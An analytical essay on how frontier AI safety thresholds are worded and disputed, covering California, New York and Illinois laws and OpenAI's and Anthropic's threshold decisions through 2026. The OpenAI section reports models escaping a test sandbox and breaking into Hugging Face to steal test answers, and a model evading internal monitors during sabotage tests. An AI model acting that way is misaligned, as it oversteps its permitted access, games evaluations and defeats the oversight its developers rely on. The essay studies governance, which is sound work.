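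New York could still tighten the wording later, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the RAISE Act (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). If the office required policies to state their cut-offs, companies might lose some of the freedom they have in California.

The Illinois General Assembly used California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Its main addition is a yearly audit, which DLA Piper (2026) calls the only such requirement in American AI law. According to DLA Piper, the auditor must be independent and suitably experienced, and must have access to all the necessary material. But the auditor checks the company against the company's own policy. To certify that a developer respected a threshold of "meaningful" help, an auditor will have to either decide what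 "meaningful" means or check only that the company followed its procedure and kept the paperwork.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says in its summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), that Illinois's act follows the same structure as the other two states' laws but adds several notable features. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at another firm, describe the act in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as part of an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. The state laws use matching definitions but differ on audits, penalties and who enforces them.

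Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly would have let a company with a broadly similar safety protocol meet a state duty by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose AI. Lawmakers could propose this only because both sets of rules require the same kind of document.

### Did the looseness make agreement possible?

In Seoul, the governments got American, Chinese and Emirati companies to sign the same text by leaving the type and level of threshold open. Probably no other approach could have worked. The first company policy was eight months old, the signatories ranged from a chatbot start-up to a maker of phones and memory chips, and nobody could defend a specific number for a threshold. A text that depended on agreed definitions would have had to wait, because the Paris workshop nine months later still had none.

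The state laws also passed quickly and by wide margins. New York's Senate approved the rewritten RAISE Act by 58 votes to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, and the Illinois House passed its bill by 110 to 0, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*. But the laws left a good deal unsettled. In November 2026, more than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still listed how detailed companies' policies should be among the choices California had to make.

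Singer and colleagues think this order of events is sensible. Governments risk locking in bad rules if they regulate early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives the state some ways to check it, so that later laws can be better informed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers required transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

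A less flattering explanation is that everyone agreed because the duty was a small burden. The big developers already had policies, as California's legislature noted. The largest fine for a single violation of SB 53 is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company it can apply to. The Seoul commitments carried no penalty, and METR's count implies that at least five of the sixteen original signatories had not done what they promised by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. METR counted twelve companies with policies, and at least one of those, Magic, was not an original signatory.

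Loosely worded rules usually also imposed light duties, so it is hard to tell which of the two helped companies and governments to agree. The exceptions help to separate them. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act both relied on the very loose phrase "unreasonable risk", and neither survived in that form. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) recounts that SB 1047 would also have required safety testing, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. Its loose wording was not enough to save it with duties that heavy. Newsom said he objected because the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them.

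SB 53, which places light requirements on companies, passed even though its wording is exact. It gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Three legislatures accepted the figure of 50 people.

The bargaining over SB 53 was mostly about the burdens it would impose. To satisfy opponents, the bill's sponsors dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying. The sponsors also narrowed several definitions, which made the law more precise. However, one change supports the idea that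 loose wording helps parties agree. The sponsors folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", so the final law does not define the abilities that a threshold is supposed to detect.

Loose wording can also put companies off. A vague promise is riskier for a company when a regulator that can fine it, rather than the company itself, decides what the promise means. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code in July 2025, complaining of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that went beyond the AI Act.

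That distinction fits the cases better than vagueness alone. Under "unreasonable risk", a court or an official would have decided how much danger was too much. Under the Seoul commitments and the three state laws, each company sets its own level, and outsiders can at most hold the company to it. The Illinois auditors will test companies against promises the companies wrote, which would also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, as Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI* reports, even though audits cost money and trade groups objected.

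There are only a few cases, and they aren't independent. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois used it as one, so their votes partly repeat California's. Still, loose wording was probably necessary in Seoul, where no common measure existed. In the state legislatures, it seems to have mattered less than low cost and the companies' control over their own thresholds.

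### The decision that governments put off

California is now working on the verification part of the bargain. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up two new laws on auditing and to recommend whether independent verification should become mandatory. Neither law requires developers to have an audit. As Moses points out, California still has no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

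Some of the people who will interpret SB 53 already know each other's readings. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined the California office that receives companies' incident reports, another joined Anthropic, and an adviser joined OpenAI. That should reduce misunderstandings between the state and the companies, but it helps legislators and the public less, because they have to rely on the published words.

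The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, starting with "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". Two and a half years earlier, Britain had co-hosted the summit at which governments agreed to develop such thresholds together. The committee says that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept and which safeguards it needs.

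The committee also worries about what happens when people interpret the same wording differently. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models because companies let it. This arrangement doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action if the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee objects to letting companies set the limit, but it doesn't want rigid rules and expects regulation to become more flexible as the technology changes. If a government set its own limit, in any form, ministers would have to defend in public how likely a catastrophe is allowed to be, a figure that the Seoul commitments and SB 53 both omit.

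## What happened when OpenAI and its critics read its cyber thresholds differently?

A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 five weeks after the law took effect. The accusation concerned one line of the *Preparedness Framework*, about what OpenAI must do once a model reaches High in cybersecurity. By the summer, the company and its critics were also arguing about whether one of its models had reached Critical. OpenAI rated a different model Critical in September, still using the definitions it had published in April 2025.

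### A safeguard with or without a condition

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, the level at which a model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High but could not rule it out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

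OpenAI based this precautionary designation on three tests. The model solved professional hacking puzzles, exploited real flaws in web applications 90% of the time, and completed 12 of 15 attacks on simulated networks, up from eight for its predecessor. OpenAI considers passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High, partly because nobody was defending the simulated networks.

A High rating in cybersecurity triggers several safeguards, including protection against misuse by customers. The dispute was about OpenAI's policy to also "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use of the model by OpenAI's own staff. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their work.

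The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, argued that the High rating had triggered this duty and that OpenAI did not appear to have met it. If so, OpenAI had broken its own policy, which SB 53 obliges it to follow. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company replied it was "confident in our compliance".

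OpenAI had already raised the problem in the system card, where it explained that it had "recently realized" that its wording was "ambiguous". It had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long operation without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy and that the requirement therefore did not apply.

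The *Preparedness Framework* uses the words "in conjunction with" in the table column that describes the risks of a High model. There, OpenAI warns that a model might undermine the company's control of every other risk if it has long-range autonomy and could also get around its technical restrictions. The next column, which lists the safeguards, doesn't mention autonomy.

OpenAI has a good argument for reading the two columns together. It headed the second "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and the only misalignment risk in that row requires autonomy. Its procedure for choosing safeguards also starts with identifying how a risk could plausibly arise in a particular deployment. If a model can't act alone for long enough to cause the harm, a safeguard against that harm achieves little.

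The critics also have good arguments from the policy's text. OpenAI wrote conditions into the safeguards column where it wanted them, for instance by requiring protection against misuse only for external deployment. The policy also lists arguments that could show that safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, and the first is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. That suggests OpenAI should make this argument in a formal safeguards report for its Safety Advisory Group to review, not use it as a reason to skip the report.

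Another passage requires a "misalignment" safeguards report for any model that is High or Critical in any area. That seems to settle the matter in the critics' favor, but OpenAI put the passage under the heading of long-range autonomy, which supports its own reading.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the policy "doesn't look ambiguous to me". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The critics' reading of the safeguards column is more natural, but OpenAI's reading better explains the safeguard's purpose.

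If the critics' reading was right, OpenAI would have had to improve its monitoring or prove to its own advisory group that the model wasn't autonomous. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this was not adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

### Was GPT-5.3-Codex autonomous?

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to complete a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack "without being directed by a human", including tricking people where necessary. In February, it had no robust test for this and no cut-off. It relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on its own experts' judgement.

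Some outside evidence supported OpenAI. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks, and the model completed none of them. In Irregular's other tests, the model sometimes stopped early, often because it gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to, and Irregular had to get it going again.

But other evidence suggested that the model could work autonomously for long periods. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI itself wrote that the model's results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for autonomous work.

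These findings don't contradict each other, because a model can work for a long time without being able to run a whole attack. But OpenAI treated its uncertainty about the two abilities in opposite ways. It acted as if the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but acted as if the model lacked autonomy even though it had no robust test for that either.

The two abilities also overlap. A model can reach High by automating whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule this out. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, even its own reading would have required the safeguards. In OpenAI's defence, the Irregular results were real evidence that the ability was missing, and a company that assumed every poorly measured ability was present would have trouble releasing anything.

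California's Attorney General could have asked a court to decide. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. According to Gallagher, no independent body can settle such a dispute before a company releases a model.

### "Of all severity levels"

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, the released GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype, could hack with their cyber safeguards off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test answers. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

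The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

A model reaches Critical under OpenAI's policy if it can do either of two things. One is to find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits "of all severity levels" for them, without human intervention. The other is to devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

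Calvin said that the prototype "looks awfully like" it met the Critical criteria, and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought so too on "a plain reading". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, said that if the break-in didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating and said that it was still reviewing the incident (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*).

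Johnston also pointed out a weakness in the critics' case. "Of all severity levels" might mean that a model must be able to build even the most serious exploits, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system, and it was unclear whether the models had used anything that severe. The phrase could also mean that flaws of any severity count, in which case the break-in would easily qualify. "Many" and "critical" are similarly unclear, since the models broke into only a few systems, and a site for sharing AI models is not obviously critical in the way that a hospital or a power grid is.

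The critics had a stronger case under the second condition, which doesn't mention severity. OpenAI had asked the models to solve a test, and the models chose the target and the route themselves. The policy's description of the risk includes attacks that use new zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, as an example of "novel" operations, and the models had used such flaws. The remaining question was whether their targets were "hardened". The policy does not define the word, but OpenAI had described its own test environment as "highly isolated".

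An early outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had called the High threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high". The height of the Critical threshold may help explain why OpenAI was slow to classify the prototype as Critical, because a company that sees a level as almost out of reach will want a lot of evidence before deciding that a model has reached it.

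OpenAI could reasonably want to finish its investigation first. It had already deactivated the prototype, which it never meant to release, so a duty to halt the prototype's development would have changed little. It also promised to take its findings to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. But in February it had treated a model as High without waiting for proof. On 7 August it confirmed that it had assessed Sol at High. In September it called another model the first it had designated Critical, so it had not rated the prototype Critical.

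The break-in also revived the argument about autonomy. Johnston said that the model "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". OpenAI could point to another part of the disputed line, "large-scale internal deployment". Only "a small number of OpenAI personnel" used the prototype, according to the company's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop. That answer would be harder to give about Sol, which was a finished product.

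However, neither reading of that line clearly covered what went wrong in July, because the models escaped during an evaluation, which is not obviously a deployment of any size. The safeguard the two sides had argued about in February might therefore not have applied to that test even if the critics had won. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

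The incident didn't require any regulator to rule on the rating either. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53's reporting duty covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. It based this on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI declared that Astra "meets" the threshold.

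Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had been trained on material from the benchmark, so it built a new version from 20 serious browser flaws made public only that summer. Astra did far better than Sol on these, and in the process it found and exploited two unreported flaws. In separate sessions with experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

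| Words in the definition of Critical | Hugging Face break-in | Astra's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits for unknown flaws | Yes | Yes |
| "Of all severity levels" | Unclear | Included full control of an operating system |
| "Many hardened real-world critical systems" | A few systems, and doubtful whether they were hardened or critical | Published examples are browsers and one operating system |
| "Without human intervention" | Yes | Yes, according to OpenAI, though experts led some of the sessions |
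| "Novel strategies" from a general goal | Arguably | OpenAI gave no separate result |

The operating-system result is close to the evidence that Johnston had said in July might be missing. OpenAI's case was weakest on the word "many", since it published only a few examples. But generalising from them is reasonable, because browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software in common use.

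OpenAI's own summary of the rating is also looser than its definition. In the summary, OpenAI says that Astra can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This wording omits the severity levels and allows for a person who helps occasionally. OpenAI wasn't hiding the difference, since it printed the full definition lower on the same page, but readers of the summary would think Critical was easier to reach than it is.

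Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports a large improvement. Astra's average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 59%. Sol scored 27%, and GPT-5.3-Codex had scored zero in February. On a separate set of challenges involving real software and hardware, Astra solved 39% of those rated Hard but none of those rated Elite.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level, but it was selective about what it paused, and only some of those pauses resulted from the rating.

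After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. With its August announcement about Astra, it also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, a significant number of these projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer. It restarted a large one on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical.

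A strict reader could object that a halt should stop everything. OpenAI's best reply is that the policy requires a halt only "until we have specified safeguards", and that it had specified them by the time it confirmed the rating. On 7 August, it knew only that it could not rule out the Critical level. The policy's wording supports this reply, but OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the policy before any model reached Critical, and in mid-August it was still promising that update.

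OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. It now required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, whether or not they had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had therefore adopted much of what the Midas Project wanted in February, without conceding that its policy had required it.

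OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and limited its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. In a test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that these and other protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk, again without giving a number. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

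### The British test

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provided stronger outside evidence on 1 December. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run without human help, while Sol failed every time. The institute took the results as a sign that AI models' hacking abilities had advanced rapidly since April.

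The result is consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating, and it fills a gap in the company's published evidence. The September tests mostly covered the first condition for Critical, finding and exploiting flaws. Zero Energy is closer to the second condition, because the models had to work out a whole attack that the test's designers had not prepared.

The institute tested the models with their safeguards off, so the result shows little about what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took just over five hours and about $50 of computing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their defences, according to Constantin's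 *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

Sol's failure supports OpenAI's distinction between High and Critical. But Sol was also one of the models that broke into Hugging Face, so a model can fail this test every time and still help breach a real company.

### Who could decide?

OpenAI's leadership had the final decision in both February and September. The British institute could test models but not change a rating, and its December report came three months after the release. A California court could interpret OpenAI's policy, but only if the Attorney General brought a case.

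The February dispute was mainly about what a sentence required OpenAI to do, so a hacking test couldn't resolve it. If a good test of autonomy had shown that the model was autonomous, the safeguards would have been required on either reading, but OpenAI didn't have such a test. In September, the question was whether a model had an ability, and Astra's results met most of the definition even on a demanding reading. OpenAI never had to explain what "of all severity levels" meant.

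It also helped that OpenAI chose the more burdensome rating. If it had rated Astra only High, critics could have complained, as they did in July, but nobody outside the company could have imposed the higher rating before release.

The description of the ability works well as a boundary object. OpenAI and its critics referred to the same levels, and the definitions stayed in use from one dispute to the next. OpenAI, Irregular and the institute each turned the general idea of dangerous hacking into their own tests. They also worked together. For example, American and British government testers had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, and the British team found a way around its safeguards in about ten hours.

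The dispute over the duty attached to the High level closely fits the definition of hidden disagreement, because the parties had not known that they read the duty differently. The line about misalignment had been public since April 2025, but it had no effect until a model reached High in cybersecurity. Critics found OpenAI's reading in the document released with that model and objected at once. OpenAI said it had only recently noticed that people might read the line differently.

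It fits only if OpenAI had held its reading all along. If the company adopted that reading when it needed to release the model, there was no earlier disagreement to hide. The public documents can't show which happened. Eisenberg's theory of strategic ambiguity predicts that a company will resist clarifying a vague promise. OpenAI volunteered a clarification in February, but it reduced the company's obligations. In July, when a clear answer about Critical might have obliged it to stop work, it gave none. By then the disagreement was no longer hidden, since Johnston could explain how the wording might defeat his own argument.

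## What happened when Anthropic's models came close to its thresholds?

Anthropic has reworded each threshold that its models came near, whereas OpenAI left its definitions of High and Critical unchanged while people argued over them. The first threshold Anthropic reworded was in its original 2023 policy and would have triggered stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. A year later, Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint" that called only for more tests and faster preparation. In the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains that it no longer thought the ability needed stricter safeguards at the level it had first chosen.

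Four other thresholds have mattered more. The table compares their wording in spring 2025 with that of version 3.4, the current version.

| Threshold | Spring 2025 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The same help for the same people, but only with chemical or biological weapons that have "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
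| Novel weapons | Substantially improve the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes | Let a well-resourced team design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Automated research, lower level | Fully automate entry-level AI research | None |
| Automated research, upper level | Dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing power and of efficiency in using it | Replace all of Anthropic's research staff at up to five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress |

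### Known weapons: safeguards without a verdict

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a precautionary designation, without determining whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons. Its policy allowed it to release a model with the stronger safeguards whether or not the model had crossed that threshold, so the answer no longer affected the release.

The safeguards included filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model. Eight days before the release, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) dropped the requirement that this protection stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wanted to steal the model. The company argued that the main danger at this threshold came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak, a trick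 that defeats the filters, than through a theft. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic relaxed the security required at this threshold just before it announced that a model might have crossed it.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for their first eleven months, until April 2026, the filters did not cover contractors' conversations with the models. Anthropic disclosed this itself in August.

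Anthropic had first applied the safeguards as a precaution, but by September 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 did have the ability. It summarised that ability as meaningfully helping someone with a basic technical background "synthesize a known weapon". This summary leaves out deploying the weapon, which the threshold includes. Nobody had much reason to dispute the omission, because the safeguards had already been in place for sixteen months.

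### Novel weapons: a clarification or a higher bar?

In spring 2026, Anthropic admitted in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that a literal reading of the novel-weapons threshold would already cover many models, but it was not treating those models as over the threshold. On 26 May it rewrote the threshold in version 3.3 of the policy "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic called the new wording a clarification in the card for its next model, Opus 4.8, but a critic said it set a higher bar.

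The critic is right about the text. The old wording covered many models in April, but Anthropic judged that no model had met the new wording by November, when its models were much stronger. Under the new definition, the team must be able to do the whole job with the model, from designing the agent to spreading it, and the missing expertise must be so scarce that only hundreds of people have it. A model that halved the time a state programme spent on one difficult step might have counted as a substantial improvement under the 2025 wording, but it would not count under the current wording if the programme still had to recruit the specialist.

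The new text is broader than the 2025 version in one respect. It no longer requires a state programme, and Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team is one with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top universities.

Anthropic also has a good case that its practice did not change. When it tested Claude Mythos Preview in April, before the rewrite, it counted experts' ratings as a signal for this threshold only if at least a third of the experts compared the model's insights to those of a world-leading specialist. The rewrite brought the text into line with the standard its evaluators were already using.

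The change was therefore a "clarification" of the threshold Anthropic already used internally, but it set a "higher bar" in the published policy. Until the Opus 4.7 card came out, an official who relied on the policy would have thought the threshold was lower than the one Anthropic applied. This fits the definition of hidden disagreement fairly well, provided the official would have objected on finding out. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the difference voluntarily, but it resolved the difference by rewording the policy rather than changing its practice.

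The burden of proof also changed. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. Under the current version, the company discusses whether it believes a threshold has been crossed. Uncertainty about known weapons was a reason for Anthropic to treat Opus 4 as over the threshold, but it treated Mythos 5.1 as under the threshold despite uncertainty about novel weapons. Someone who knew only that a model was "below the threshold" could not tell which rule Anthropic had used.

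### The November judgement on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work with the model on a project about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants on one project and 14 of 16 on the other thought they could not have finished in time without it.

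The teams worked faster, but their plans were poor. None scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overrated small variations on existing work as new ideas. The best report came from a team of experts in those viruses. If the model could replace scarce experts, a team without them should do about as well. One top report is weak evidence, though, and in a similar exercise in June with Mythos 5, pairs that included a generalist had taken the first two places.

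Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below the threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not said what higher number would have put it above. He also doubted that the method would predict a sudden jump in ability. The first complaint is hard to answer because, although Anthropic's text now describes the ability in more detail than in 2025, a reader given the same scores still could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold.

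### Automated research: the threshold that disappeared

Until February 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for automated research. The lower one covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that identified the main ways the model might pursue harmful aims of its own and explained how the company had dealt with them.

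On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published the report on the model's sabotage risk that crossing the threshold would have required, much as it had taken precautions with Opus 4 without declaring a threshold crossed.

Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the lower threshold in version 3.0 of its policy. It kept an upper one and began publishing regular risk reports on all its released models, whether or not they had crossed a threshold. Outsiders therefore got more information than the old threshold would have given them, but they lost an early warning. Anthropic seems to recognise the loss. In version 3.4, it says that adding "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" might be sensible.

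Anthropic had to revise the new threshold almost immediately. Version 3.0 referred to AI compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI systems improve or the productivity of the researchers who improve them. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace. Anthropic says on its website that the edit did not significantly change the substance, but acknowledges "some substantive changes" in its changelog.

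The policy's own example shows how far apart the two readings are. Progress in an ordinary year might be 9-fold, from using three times as much computing power and getting three times as much out of each unit. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, making progress 81-fold.

Now suppose that AI tools make every researcher twice as productive, and that this doubles the pace of efficiency gains but does nothing to the supply of chips:

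doubled productivity = 3 × (3 × 3) = 27-fold progress

A 27-fold gain in a year equals one and a half ordinary years of progress (9^1.5 = 27). To make two years of progress, or 81-fold, with the same chips, researchers would have to make each unit of computing 27 times as useful, which is three years' worth of efficiency gains. Even the 27-fold figure is optimistic, because it assumes that researchers who work twice as fast find improvements twice as fast. They may run out of easy ideas, or spend the time they save waiting for experiments to finish.

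Evidence from inside Anthropic supports this. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR, which had studied the company's internal data, estimated that its models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Staff estimates would have put Anthropic far beyond the threshold if it were read as a measure of productivity, but the company was close to the threshold on the reading it chose.

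The baseline also changed. By version 3.4, Anthropic compared the pace of progress with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it had seen without much help from AI. If the expected pace were 9-fold a year but the fastest had been 12-fold, reaching the threshold would now take 144-fold progress, not 81-fold. The rule is reasonable because an unusually productive period without help from AI could otherwise cross a threshold about AI. But it also makes the result depend on which past years Anthropic thinks owed little to AI, and its own staff disagree about that.

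### Met, though not by any model

By August 2026, Anthropic was close enough to its threshold that small choices of wording mattered. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), the company said that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

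Outsiders learned of this because METR was allowed to read the private version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

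In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined later data. Most of its team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. METR's main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that roughly 80% of the increase was due to AI.

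With a range of 1.3 to 3, the true figure could be above or below 2, so people who accepted the same evidence could reach different verdicts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold "has already been crossed". On 9 November, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Mowshowitz objected to that judgement.

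The next day, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to investors before selling them shares. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant passage. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

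The system card and the prospectus are consistent, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Counting expectations makes sense because benchmarks measure models that researchers have already built, so by the time scores show a doubling, the faster research is months old. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic has not revealed which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and its forecasts are among the material it redacted from METR's assessment. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative. Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help other developers speed up.

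It is also unclear what the declaration obliges Anthropic to do. At this threshold, the company plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour, and systematically test its models' aims. Other duties apply only if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. These duties include outside review of heavily redacted risk reports and the promises to delay development in some circumstances. Anthropic has declared that its pace of progress meets the threshold but has not designated a model, so a strict reader could conclude that no highly capable model exists yet and that these duties have not begun. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications".

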